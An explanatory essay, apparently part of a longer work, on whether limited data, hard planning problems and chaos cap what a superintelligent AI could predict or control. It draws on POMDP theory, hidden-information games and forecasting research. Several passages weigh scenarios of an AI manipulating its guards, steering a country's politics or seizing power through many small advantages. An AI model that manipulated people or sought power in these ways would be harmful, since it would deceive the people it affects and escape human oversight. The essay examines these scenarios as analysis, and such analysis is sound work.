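When researchers can't run a trial, chance sometimes creates a similar comparison. If a clinic has too few places and fills them by lottery, comparing the people who won places with those who didn't gives good evidence about the effect of treatment. Economists have used such natural experiments for decades, and an AI could search for them on a far larger scale. Dominitz and Manski criticize the method because it requires the lottery to affect health only through the treatment, and because it reveals the effect only for people whose treatment depended on the draw, who may not be the people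 a decision concerns. Some subjects offer very few cases to compare. There is only one climate history, for example, and several models fit it reasonably well while predicting quite different amounts of warming.

*Limits of and to (artificial) Intelligence*, a sceptical forum essay, argues that solving a problem takes specific data, which may be hard to get even when data in general are plentiful, and that cost and ethics restrict which experiments anyone can run. Although cost restricts every agent, ethical limits wouldn't restrain an AI that doesn't care about ethics.

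### What the theorem implies for language models

Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, applies the argument to AGI. If two things are correlated, the first may cause the second, the second may cause the first, or something else may cause both. A neural network trained only on observations of them cannot in general determine which, however large it is. Thomas concludes that progress towards AGI needs new theory more than it needs data or scale. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) finds that, in the worst-case systems it studies, even infinite observational data leave out an amount of information that grows with the square of the system's size. The paper offers this as one reason why training a model to predict need not make it good at judging the effects of interventions.

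This is a sound objection to the idea that prediction from passive data is always enough. It has less force against actual language models, because their training text is full of reports from people who intervened, including drug trials, engineering failures and recipes that went wrong. Under the theorem, one can use evidence about doing to answer questions about doing, even if that evidence is secondhand. Developers also train models by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from the results, and Bareinboim and colleagues place this method at the second level. But if existing knowledge doesn't settle a question and answering it requires an experiment nobody has run, reading more text of the same kind won't provide the answer.

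### What can computing add?

A sceptic can state the general point with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. Suppose a source produces some data, and an agent computes a result from those data alone. Then

information in the result about the source ≤ information in the data about the source

Information here means mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose an agent considers worlds A and B equally likely. It needs one bit to decide between them, but the patients' records provide zero bits because both worlds produce the same records with the same probabilities. Anything the agent computes from the records will also provide zero bits about which world it is in. As *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) puts it, "No amount of processing is a substitute for having sufficient, salient data."

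The inequality counts all the information in the data, whether or not anyone can extract it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an intercepted encrypted message. Someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it and read the enemy's plans, so the message contained the plans all along, but they were useless to anyone who couldn't break the code. In this sense computation can "create usable information". The paper describes this as invalidating the inequality, whereas *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses the same measure, states that transforming data doesn't violate the inequality and only makes existing information easier to use. The second description is clearer because the inequality still holds for mutual information. Computation increases only the part of that information that a reasoner with limited computing power can use.

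That part can grow enormously. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at board games by playing against itself, without learning from human games. By the standard measures it learned next to nothing, because a short description of the rules and the training method already determines the result. The paper rejects that conclusion and defines epiplexity, a measure of the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. It makes the same case for mathematicians who prove theorems from axioms, and for synthetic training data.

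Thinking harder helps when the answer follows from information an agent already has. AlphaZero had the complete rules of its games, but nobody has the complete rules for a disease or an economy, so an agent has to find out which rules apply before it can work out their consequences. Yudkowsky may still be right that people leave much of the information in their evidence unused. The inequality doesn't measure how much, and a superintelligence could gain a large advantage from that information without exceeding the limit.

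### Would a machine choose better assumptions?

Dominitz and Manski make a prediction that goes beyond the mathematics. They think intelligence shows in how well a decision maker judges which possibilities to take seriously, and they predict that machines built with current methods will not do this better than people when data are missing. They base this on a review of published machine-learning methods, which mostly assume that data are missing at random. They found none that gave a range of possible answers rather than a single one. They acknowledge that companies may have better unpublished methods, and that some new approach might succeed in ways nobody can yet imagine.

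How a program fills gaps in a table is weaker evidence than the bounds themselves, because it shows little about what a general system would do if someone asked it why the data were missing. Such a system could calculate the same bounds, consider why people refused to answer and look for records that would help. Experiments could test whether it would choose better assumptions than an expert, but Dominitz and Manski report none. They also don't claim to refute catastrophe scenarios. They mention warnings of human extinction only in passing, and discuss instead the danger that people will trust machines too much.

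They say the law of decreasing credibility applies "both to humans and to machines". If nobody has the data to settle a question, an AI can't out-reason people on it, but this doesn't affect the AI's lead on other questions. It may also gain a lead on such questions if it can collect and combine more varied sources than people can.

An agent can also act without settling the question. When the evidence leaves a range of possibilities, one rule Manski favours is minimax regret, which means choosing the option whose worst possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest. Suppose a company launching a product gains a million dollars for every percentage point by which the true share of people who would answer yes to the survey exceeds 50 per cent, and loses a million for every point below. Launching could lose up to 9.7 million dollars, while holding back could forgo up to 23.2 million, so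 under this rule the company should launch. If it broke even at 35 per cent instead, it should launch whatever the non-respondents think. Both an AI with a harmful aim and the people trying to stop it could choose between plans in this way.

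## What does an agent lose when it sees only part of the world?

Dominitz and Manski's bounds apply to someone who has only a fixed set of records. An agent that can act can gather more information by looking behind a door, asking a question or waiting for news. Each of these takes time or other resources, so the agent has to decide when it knows enough to stop.

The standard model of this problem is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It consists of:

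- the states the world could be in
- the actions the agent can take
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action
- the reward for each action in each state
- the observations the agent might receive
- the probability of each observation, given the action and the state it led to

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action, so an agent that could see the state would not need its history. A POMDP agent gets only an observation, and places that look alike may require different actions. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes a robot with a map of an office building that is almost certain it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh. If it assumed it was on the likelier floor, it would never stop to read a sign to find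 out which floor it was on.

So the agent keeps a belief state, which assigns a probability b(s) to every state s. After an action a and an observation o, it calculates

new b(s′) = P(o | s′, a) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | a, b)

The sum runs over all the states the agent might have been in and predicts where the action has taken it. The first factor applies Bayes' rule by giving more weight to states that make the observation likely, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a correct belief state is all the memory the agent needs, because further detail about the past would add nothing to what it knows about the present. But the agent must already know every probability in the list above to calculate its belief state.

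An agent can use memory to make up for limited sensing. In one example, a robot moves along a row of four squares. The third from the west is a goal it would recognise, and the other three look identical. It starts in one of those three, and one move in ten goes the wrong way. If it remembers moving east twice without seeing the goal, it can be 74 per cent sure that it is at the eastern end.

### The tiger behind the door

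The best-known example has two doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. The agent earns 10 points for opening the prize door and loses 100 for opening the tiger's door. It can also give up 1 point to listen for the tiger, and it hears the tiger behind the correct door 85 per cent of the time.

With no information, opening a door pays −45 on average. A growl from the left raises the probability that the tiger is on the left to 0.85, and opening the right-hand door would then pay

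0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5

After one growl from the left, the agent is 85 per cent sure which door is safe, but it still shouldn't open it. A second growl from the left raises the probability to about 0.97 and the expected payoff of opening the door to about +6.7. If the second growl comes from the right instead, the probability returns to 0.5, and the agent has lost 2 points without learning which door is safe.

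Since growls on opposite sides cancel out, a natural rule is to open a door once one side leads by some number of growls. Over a single round, these rules would pay:

| Rule | Average number of listens | Average payoff, less the cost of listening |
|---|---|---|
| Open a door at random | 0 | −45 |
| Open at a lead of one | 1 | −7.5 |
| Open at a lead of two | 2.7 | +4.0 |
| Open at a lead of three | 4.2 | +5.2 |
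| Open at a lead of four | 5.7 | +4.2 |
| See through the doors | 0 | +10 |

Imperfect hearing recovers about 50 of the 55 points that separate a blind guess from full sight. Once the agent has heard three more sounds from one door than from the other, listening again loses more points than the added certainty gains. In the version that Kaelbling and colleagues solve, the game restarts after each door is opened, so listening also delays the next prize, and the best plan is to open a door at a lead of two.

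Worse hearing makes the agent much slower. If listening is right only 65 per cent of the time, the agent should wait for a lead of five. That takes about 15 listens on average, which use up more points than the prize is worth, so the agent loses points in the long run even with the best plan. The stakes matter as much as the hearing. If the penalty for opening the tiger's door were only 10 points, the agent in the repeated game should open a door after a single growl. An agent can therefore act on much poorer information when it has little to lose.

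An agent also has to account for its own ignorance. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) examines planners that save computation by assuming that the uncertainty will disappear. An agent that knows where the tiger is gains nothing by listening for it, so a planner that makes this assumption never listens.

### How hard can planning get?

The tiger problem is easy because it has only two states. After 20 listens there are 1,048,576 possible sequences of growls, but only the difference between the number of left and right growls matters, and it can take just 21 values. In most problems the history can't be summarized so simply, and the number of histories grows exponentially with time. Planning over beliefs instead of histories is also hard, because a world with 100 states has about 43 trillion different belief states even if the agent measures probabilities in steps of a tenth.

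Theorists have shown that these difficulties are real in the worst case:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Find the best plan for a fixed number of steps, with all probabilities known | PSPACE-complete |
| Estimate the value of the best plan to within a fixed error, with total reward between 0 and 1 | PSPACE-hard |
| Find the best plan that uses only the latest observation | NP-hard |
| Decide whether any plan reaches a given value, over an unlimited future | Undecidable |
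| Learn a near-best plan in an unknown world | Can take exponentially many trials |

In 1987, Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that planning a limited number of steps ahead with only partial observations is PSPACE-complete, even if the agent has a perfect description of its world. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Complete problems are the hardest in the class, and nearly all experts believe they take exponential time in the worst case. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, add that even writing down a near-best plan can take an impractical amount of space, under standard assumptions about complexity.

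A problem is undecidable if no program can give the right answer in every case. According to *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), planning is undecidable even for an agent that receives no observations. This matters less when later rewards count for less. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), which proposes adding belief states to language models, uses a version of the tiger problem in which each step's delay cuts a reward's value by 5 per cent. A reward 200 steps away is then worth less than a twenty-thousandth of one today. An agent can therefore ignore everything beyond some date and, as Kaelbling and colleagues note, get as close as it likes to the best possible value. It still can't always determine whether that value lies exactly on a given threshold.

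A lock with 20 switches illustrates the result about learning. Each switch can be up or down, and only one combination opens the lock. An agent that gets no feedback until it has set all 20 may need about a million attempts. If the lock clicks whenever a switch is right, the agent will make at most 20 wrong tries. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) describes the hard cases for learning in the same way, as "pathological" problems whose observations carry no useful information.

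### When observations are informative

Golowich and colleagues noticed that the simpler of the 1987 hardness proofs also relies on an agent that observes nothing about the hidden state. They study what happens when observations are at least somewhat informative, and measure how informative they are with a number γ. For any two belief states, the probabilities of observations they imply must differ by at least γ times as much as the beliefs do. γ is 0.7 for a growl in the tiger problem, 0.5 for a sensor that shows the true state half the time and a random one otherwise, and zero for the patients' records from worlds A and B, which no amount of data could tell apart.

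For any fixed γ above zero, an agent can plan almost optimally using only a fairly short stretch of recent observations, because the influence of older ones fades exponentially. This reduces the planning time from exponential to quasipolynomial, or roughly K^(log K) for a problem of size K. That can still mean around 10^30 steps when K is 1,000, and under a common assumption about computational complexity, no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

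Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, get similar speed from a weaker condition. They require only that some rule for guessing the state from a single observation is right with at least a fixed probability, whatever the state. If that probability is 10 per cent, the chance that every guess over 44 steps is wrong is below 1 per cent. The agent can't tell which guess was right, but it can keep track of when it probably last knew the state and work forward from there.

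Similar conditions help with learning. Liu and colleagues prove that if the observations over a few steps are enough to distinguish mixtures of hidden states, a learner needs only polynomially many trials, though the computation can remain hard. Questions about long-run goals can be undecidable for POMDPs in general, but *Revelations* (2024) identifies a class of POMDPs for which they are decidable. It illustrates the class with a problem in which an agent listens for a tiger and learns for certain where it is one time in 20.

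None of these theorems establishes how informative the real world is, but they do suggest that this depends partly on the agent. Golowich and colleagues remark that people usually can't change how a system behaves but can often install more or better sensors. The hardness results also apply to people, so a sceptic who cites them still has to show that an AI's approximations would be no better than a person's.

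### Must a general agent contain a model of its world?

The planners above know the probabilities that govern their world. A real agent has to learn them, even if it is trained directly on many tasks, as the theorem mentioned earlier from *General agents contain world models* shows. Jonathan Richens and three colleagues at Google DeepMind proved the theorem for a simple kind of world with finitely many states and fixed probabilities. The agent sees the current state in full and can get from any state to any other.

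The agent accepts goals made of up to n sub-goals in sequence, including a choice between such sequences. For every goal of this kind, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. An outsider who sees only how it responds to different goals can then recover the probability P of each transition, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method is to offer the agent choices between two goals. Suppose that pressing a button starts a machine with some unknown probability. The agent will press it 100 times, and can aim either for the machine to start at most 60 times or for it to start more than 60 times. Its first move commits it to one of these goals. A competent agent picks the likelier one. By varying the number 60 and seeing where the agent switches, the outsider learns how often the machine starts.

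If P is 0.5, δ is 0.1 and the agent can handle 101 sub-goals, the error is at most about 7 percentage points. With 10,001 sub-goals, it is at most 0.7 points. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one must have P right to within 7 points if it can handle 1,001 sub-goals. For rare events, the error can be much larger relative to P. If P is one in a thousand, the agent with 101 sub-goals could be wrong by nearly five times the true probability, so a very capable agent could still badly misjudge unlikely accidents.

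Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in an artificial world of 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The world models the method recovered were still fairly accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

This gives the sceptics a rigorous version of their inference from limited knowledge to limited control, but the theorem covers only agents that do well on many long goals. The same paper proves that an agent whose only goal is the immediate result of its next action can perform perfectly without any model that an outsider could recover. The theorem also leaves open whether a machine's best model of an economy would be slightly or vastly better than an economist's.

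The theorem also assumes that its agent sees the whole state. Richens and colleagues expect the constraints to be stronger when part of the state is hidden, but in 2025 they left open what an agent would then have to learn about the hidden part. The tiger problem shows why the answer isn't obvious. The agent can carry out the best plan with only a counter that records which side leads and by how much. The same counter would be best if listening were right 90 per cent of the time, so watching the agent play wouldn't reveal how good its hearing is. A new theorem would have to settle whether a wide range of goals would force the agent to learn such things.

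### Poker, Stratego and other games

Games with hidden information test how well a machine plays against people who also see only part of the game. In Texas hold'em poker, a player's two hidden cards can be any of 1,326 pairs. By 2019, programs had beaten top professionals at the two-player game and reached superhuman play with several players. According to *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025), the methods behind the most successful programs need more computation as the number of hidden possibilities grows, which long prevented their use in larger games.

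In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks in one of more than 10^33 possible ways. A project published in 2022 spent millions of dollars on the game, but its program did not surpass the best human players. Sokota and colleagues trained their program, Ataraxos, for a few thousand dollars. It played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. The match lasted three weeks, and Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he could search for weaknesses between games.

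Ataraxos handles the hidden pieces in three steps:

1. A neural network plays against itself from scratch and learns to choose moves and predict results.
2. Another network learns from these games to guess the opponent's pieces from what a player can see. The true arrangement is on record, so training can correct every guess.
3. During a match, the program draws plausible arrangements from the guessing network, plays out possible moves against each, and shifts its choice towards the moves that did best.

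The sampled arrangements serve as an approximate belief state. Nobody could store 10^33 probabilities, but a well-chosen sample was enough to beat the world's best player. The same approach produced record results in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own.

Other games give similar results. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) reports superhuman play at Fog of War chess, which hides much of the opponent's position. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Straka, Lisý and Schmid trained a program to play a real-time strategy game with a mostly hidden map. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

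These margins are smaller than in chess. Counting draws as half, Ataraxos took 85 per cent of the points, and the Generals.io program won 74 and 64 per cent of its games. The ratings quoted earlier imply that Stockfish would take about 98 per cent of the points against Carlsen. Sokota and colleagues explain that playing Stratego well requires a lot of randomness, so weaker players beat top players more often than they would in chess. Hidden information probably narrows a stronger player's lead, but these games differ in too many other ways to tell by how much.

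*AlphaDefect* (2026) measures how much a program loses by not seeing the future in one card game, Slay the Spire 2. It compares the program's usual search, which uses only what a player would know, with a version that also sees the true future, including the cards still to come. On 618 positions from late in the game, the win rate with foresight was only 2.8 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 0.0 to 5.5), so the true benefit may be close to nothing. In the tiger problem, by contrast, full sight would nearly double the best listener's payoff.

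### From a simulator to the open world

The games show that hidden information alone does not protect people from a stronger reasoner. Niemeijer saw no more of the board than Ataraxos did, and he lost because the program made better use of what both could see.

But every one of these programs trained in a perfect copy of the game it would later play. Sokota and colleagues limit their conclusion to problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed". Their own simulator processes millions of positions a second, and Straka and colleagues report over 40 million frames a second for theirs. A simulator also provides the rules, a full list of what might be hidden, and a record of what actually was. A negotiator has none of these. Nobody can list everything the other side might know, and the negotiator may never learn what terms the other side would have accepted.

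To train the same way for the open world, an agent would first have to build a simulator from data, so the limits on evidence apply again. If the simulator is wrong about something, the agent will practise moves that work only in the simulator. In chaotic systems such as the weather, even a simulator with the right laws drifts from reality because nobody can measure the starting state exactly.

How much this restricts an AI depends on the task. An attacker can install a copy of a widely used program and practise breaking into it thousands of times, but an AI that wanted to outmanoeuvre a foreign government would have no copy to practise on. It would have to rely on what it had learned from history, news and its own dealings with people. Superhuman play at Stratego is weak evidence that it would do this better than an experienced diplomat.

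## How far ahead can anything predict, and how close are people to that limit?

Even an agent with a perfect simulator has to start it from the present state of the world, which it can measure only with limited precision. In many systems, a small measurement error stays small. If we misjudge a train's position by a metre but know its speed, our forecast for an hour later is still off by about a metre. In a chaotic system, the error keeps multiplying until the forecast is no better than a guess.

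### How fast errors grow

Call the starting error δ and the largest error the forecaster can accept Δ. If the error grows in proportion to e^(λt), where t is time, it reaches Δ after

prediction horizon ≈ (1/λ) × ln(Δ / δ)

Mathematicians call λ the Lyapunov exponent. Its inverse, the Lyapunov time, is how long an error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. The encyclopedia article *Chaos theory* gives Lyapunov times of about a millisecond for chaotic electrical circuits, a few days for the weather (though this is unproven), and 4 to 5 million years for the inner solar system. A forecaster who can accept an error a thousand times the starting one can predict about seven Lyapunov times ahead. That is about seven milliseconds for the circuit and roughly 30 million years for the inner planets, so a chaotic system can still be predictable over any period that people care about.

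The forecast horizon grows with the logarithm of measurement precision, so long forecasts require very precise measurements. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more finely adds about seven Lyapunov times to the horizon, and adding another seven requires another thousandfold improvement.

Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works through an idealised game as part of a series on chaos for AI Impacts. Three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm, stand a distance L of 5 cm apart on a flat, frictionless board. The player wants the ball to bounce between them for as long as possible. To see how an error grows, imagine two balls that set off in the same direction along paths a tiny distance d apart:

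1. The balls hit the first disk at slightly different points, where its surface faces directions that differ by an angle of at least d/R.
2. The bounce doubles this angle, so the balls leave on paths that diverge by at least 2d/R.
3. The next disk is at least L away, so by the time the balls get there they are at least (2L/R) × d apart.

With these measurements 2L/R is 5, so every bounce multiplies the error by at least five. Twelve bounces multiply it by about 244 million, which turns the width of an atom into 2.4 cm. By then one ball could hit the middle of a disk that the other misses completely. The formula gives the horizon for other starting errors:

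| Starting error | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.9 |
| 1 micrometre | 6.2 |
| 1 nanometre | 10.4 |
| The width of an atom (0.1 nanometres) | 11.9 |

Each thousandfold improvement in precision lets a forecaster predict a pinball for about four more bounces. For an 80-gram steel ball, the uncertainty principle alone would allow a little over 20 bounces, though heat and the roughness of the surfaces would spoil the forecast sooner. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict more than 12, on the grounds that quantum mechanics forbids locating the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. That isn't quite right for something as heavy as a pinball, but the correction hardly weakens his argument, since precision some ten million times finer would add only about ten bounces.

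The table also shows that even a low limit on prediction can be well beyond what people achieve. Someone who judges the ball's position to the nearest millimetre can predict about two bounces ahead, so a machine that reached the atomic limit would predict six times as far. At a metre per second, though, the ten extra bounces might take only about half a second.

Some systems may be harder to predict than the formula implies. Under the formula, a forecaster can always predict further ahead by measuring more finely. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that this fails in certain fluids with motion on many scales, because small eddies become unpredictable faster than large ones and then disturb the large ones. Suppose, for illustration, that halving the size of the smallest eddy we can measure adds a day to the forecast, the next halving adds half a day, the next a quarter, and so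 on. Better instruments could then never extend the forecast by more than two days in total.

AI Impacts puts the useful limit of weather simulations at about ten days, after which the historical average for the place is a better guide. AI does not remove this limit and may make it harder to detect. Sidik's *AI meets its match* reports Selz and Craig's finding that AI weather models fail to account for the butterfly effect, the rapid growth of tiny disturbances into large ones. Such a model might forecast the next few days well and still be a poor guide to how far ahead anyone can forecast.

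Some statistics of a chaotic system can be predicted even when individual events can't. Nobody can forecast whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next July, but past records show how often it rains there in July. In their introduction to the AI Impacts series, Heninger and Aysja Johnson accept that a superintelligence might be better than people at predicting such statistics and might find patterns that people have missed. They add that in some systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably. They conclude that some abilities have provable limits, and that extra intelligence is worth much less where prediction fails.

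### Are people chaotic?

People matter more to the argument about danger than weather and pinballs do. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) collects evidence of chaos at every scale from single neurons to road traffic. In one experiment, researchers flashed a light at the retinas of salamander larvae and of people. Below 9 flashes a second, the retina responded to each flash in the same way. Above 9, its response repeated only every second flash, and above 12 only every fourth. Such repeated doubling is a classic route into chaos. Above 15, the response became chaotic, and the human subjects said the light seemed to flicker.

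The evidence that whole brains are chaotic is mixed. Recordings made during epileptic seizures show clear chaos, with uncertainty doubling every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. Researchers disagree about whether recordings of normal brain activity show chaos or noise.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) infers that where a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate copy that physics allows would stop matching it within about a second. This counts against one imagined method of manipulation, in which an AI tests thousands of messages on a simulation of its victim and sends the one that works. It counts more strongly against stories in which an AI says something that slightly alters its guard's tone of voice in the next conversation, starting a chain of events that ends in factories for deadly nanomachines. No agent could foresee every step. But AI Impacts acknowledges that few people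 base their worries on such stories.

Much human behaviour is also easy to predict without simulating anyone's neurons. A manager knows that most of the staff will turn up on Monday, and a swindler knows roughly what share of people will answer a letter. AI Impacts suggests that rules of thumb like these may be the best way to predict people. If so, the limit on manipulation depends on how much better such rules could get, which can't be worked out from chaos theory.

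### Does intelligence help with long-range plans?

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman use unpredictability to argue that AI will not take control of the world. They expect AI to surpass people in software engineering, hacking and parts of science, and they assume for the sake of argument that somebody will build a system that can carry out plans lasting years. But they doubt that such a system would be much better than people at making those plans.

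Barak and Edelman argue that forecasts get worse the further ahead they reach, until the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule. They conclude that intelligence helps most on questions of middling difficulty. They cite the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to skip "clocklike" questions, which simple rules answer well enough, and "cloud-like" ones, which nobody can answer. On this view, a company would gain a lot from AI engineers and much less from an AI chief executive. Barak and Edelman add that an AI with long-term aims would be competing with people who have AI engineers, analysts and security tools of their own.

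For evidence, they turn to the test scores of Swedish men at army entrance:

| Occupation | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings, thousand kronor |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
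| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |

They argue that if the ability to process information were the key to leading a company or a country, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent of scorers. The average head of a large firm scores only at about the edge of the top fifth.

These figures are weak evidence about machines. Among the chief executives, scores rise with the size of the firm, and larger firms presumably need longer plans. AI Impacts offers another explanation for the pattern, that firms trade some intelligence for other qualities, such as charisma. The data also cover only humans, so they can't show what a mind far outside the human range would add.

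One reader also objected that the essay had the occupations backwards, since many companies plan for the next quarter, while the mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture well before Grigori Perelman made it work. Another pointed out that an AI needs only one long-range strategy that people can't match, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that no such strategy exists.

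Barak and Edelman's second argument is about training. If a system gets its reward only at the end of a long task, and any step can lead to a dead end, it will rarely see a reward to learn from. With a 5 per cent risk at each step, it would complete a 100-step task about 6 times in 1,000. They wrote this when GPT-3 was still a leading language model and reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games. The exponential decline in rewards as tasks get longer also depends on the system getting no feedback along the way. A commenter criticising Heninger's pinball essay cites a 2023 study by Hilton and colleagues, who found that one part of the number of samples a learner needed did not depend on task length, and the rest grew only in proportion to it.

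AI Impacts agrees with Barak and Edelman that an AI's lead in chaotic domains may be smaller than one might expect, but thinks it unlikely that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. Many things that people do badly don't seem inherently unpredictable, and finding good rules of thumb for the rest is a hard problem that intelligence helps with.

Even a small advantage in prediction can be decisive if an agent can use it often enough. Suppose two investors make opposing bets and one of them wins 52 per cent of the time. That investor has about an 89 per cent chance of being ahead after 1,000 independent bets of equal size, and is almost certain to be ahead after 10,000. A seizure of power looks more like a single large bet, for which an edge of 2 points would be worth little. But an AI that first spent years earning money and winning contracts would be making many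 small bets, and the same edge could add up.

Chess is the best-documented test of whether people with tools can keep up with programs working alone. For some years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, teams of a person and a program beat programs playing alone. According to the 2026 essay *AI is not normal technology*, the human partner became useless around 2013, and Barak and Edelman themselves acknowledge that the human is now probably superfluous. They would answer that a company's prospects, unlike a chess position, depend on hidden causes and chance.

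### Control without prediction

Critics of the argument from chaos object that it would rule out ambitious plans that people have already carried out. If planning required prediction and chaos made prediction impossible, nobody could have travelled to the Moon or lived through a winter in Antarctica. People did both by finding the parts of the world that behave regularly and by building machines that keep the irregular parts out.

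The sceptic's conclusion would follow if people had already found most of the regularities, leaving only noise for a superintelligence to work on. That claim goes far beyond the mathematics of chaos, and it would mean that human science and technology are nearly finished, which few people believe. A commenter on AI Impacts' essay complained that it conflated two questions. He agreed that a superintelligence will not be omniscient, but still expected it to be far more capable than people.

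Another reply is that we can often control what we can't predict. In the three-disk example, suppose the player can nudge the ball before every bounce, correcting its path to within a millimetre. The error grows to about 5 millimetres by the next disk, where the player corrects it again. The ball can keep bouncing for as long as the player keeps making these corrections, even though the player can never predict more than two bounces ahead.

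According to a comment under the forum version of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, speed, forecasting and force can substitute for one another. A controller that reacts quickly enough can manage with poor forecasts and little force. Kapitza's pendulum balances upside down with no sensing or forecasting, because its pivot vibrates very fast. Fusion reactors hold turbulent plasma in place with fast but fairly simple controllers.

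Commenters in the same thread dispute Heninger's inference about skill. He writes that a player who can't predict what will happen can't plan a strategy that works consistently. But he also explains that professionals win by catching the ball on a flipper and aiming it at ramps where its path is predictable. According to one commenter, the best can play for days without losing a ball. So the 12-bounce limit is real but has little effect on how well anyone can play. The commenters also list ways to get a high score without playing well, such as moving the ball with a magnet or opening the back of the machine and reprogramming it.

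As AI Impacts explains, however, controlling a chaotic system requires acting faster than errors grow and being able to push on the system in the same ways as the disturbances do. Complete control of a brain would take microscopic interventions inside the skull more than once a second. Some commenters on the AI Impacts essay add that a chaotic system drifts away as soon as the controller loses contact with it, and that an opponent correcting in the other direction with quicker feedback may not need to be as intelligent as the controller. An AI that wanted to steer a country's politics would therefore have to keep adjusting, which would give people more opportunities to notice it than a single hidden push would.

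### Are people already near the limit?

How close people are to the limit of possible performance varies by task. AI Impacts illustrates this with three games. Almost everyone can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can do better. In chess, the limit is far above the best human players, while in the chaotic parts of pinball it is low for any player, human or machine. People disagree about which of these games politics, war and persuasion resemble.

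In their 2025 essay on AI as a "normal technology", the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor say they think people are close to the ceiling in many practical tasks. They hold that many of these tasks have a high irreducible error, which comes from chance in the events themselves and which no forecaster can remove. They chose forecasting and persuasion as test cases, and predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams with simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

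A common way to score forecasts shows what the claim about irreducible error amounts to. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the available evidence justifies a probability p and the forecaster says q, then on average

expected score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

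A forecaster's expected Brier score is the sum of the irreducible error and the error from the forecaster's own mistake. If the evidence justifies 70 per cent, a perfect forecaster will average 0.21, and one who says 60 per cent will average 0.22. The perfect forecaster's score is less than 5 per cent lower, and no amount of intelligence could increase that difference.

Nobody can observe p, however. Someone who keeps saying 53 per cent about events to which fuller evidence would give 95 per cent would also average 0.22, and could improve a great deal. The irreducible part of the error also depends on what the forecaster can observe. A commenter on the pinball essay gives the example of a coin toss, which is pure chance to someone in the room but may be predictable to a robot that films it with a high-speed camera. An AI that reads only the same newspapers as everyone else would therefore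 have the same irreducible error as they do, but better sources would lower it.

*AI is not normal technology* argues that we can't judge how random the world is from our own level of understanding. Its example is predicting the shapes of proteins, where accuracy had levelled off at about 40 per cent before the program AlphaFold reached about 90. This shows that a plateau in human performance isn't proof of a ceiling. But the example is little help in judging how predictable elections are, because protein shapes depend on stable physics and election results don't.

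### How the forecasting prediction is faring

*AI is not normal technology* cites results from the Forecasting Research Institute, which compares how well people and AI systems forecast. Language models now forecast better than the median member of the public. They still trail superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts, by about 20 per cent, or roughly a year of progress at recent rates. The institute projects, by extending the trend in a straight line, that models will match superforecasters by the middle of 2027.

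These numbers don't support the essay's claim that Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction is already being falsified. They predicted that AI would not forecast meaningfully better than trained people, and on these figures it does not yet do as well. Matching them in 2027 would also be consistent with that prediction. Extending the trend in a straight line also assumes that progress won't slow near the level of the best people, which is what the two sides disagree about. If superforecasters are close to the irreducible error, the models' scores should flatten soon after catching up with them. If the scores keep falling at the same rate for another year or two, people were not near the limit.

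An overall average could mislead in either direction, because a model might catch up on questions with plenty of past data but still lag on coups and elections. A proper test would report results for geopolitical questions separately and compare the models with teams of trained forecasters aided by software.

### How the persuasion prediction is faring

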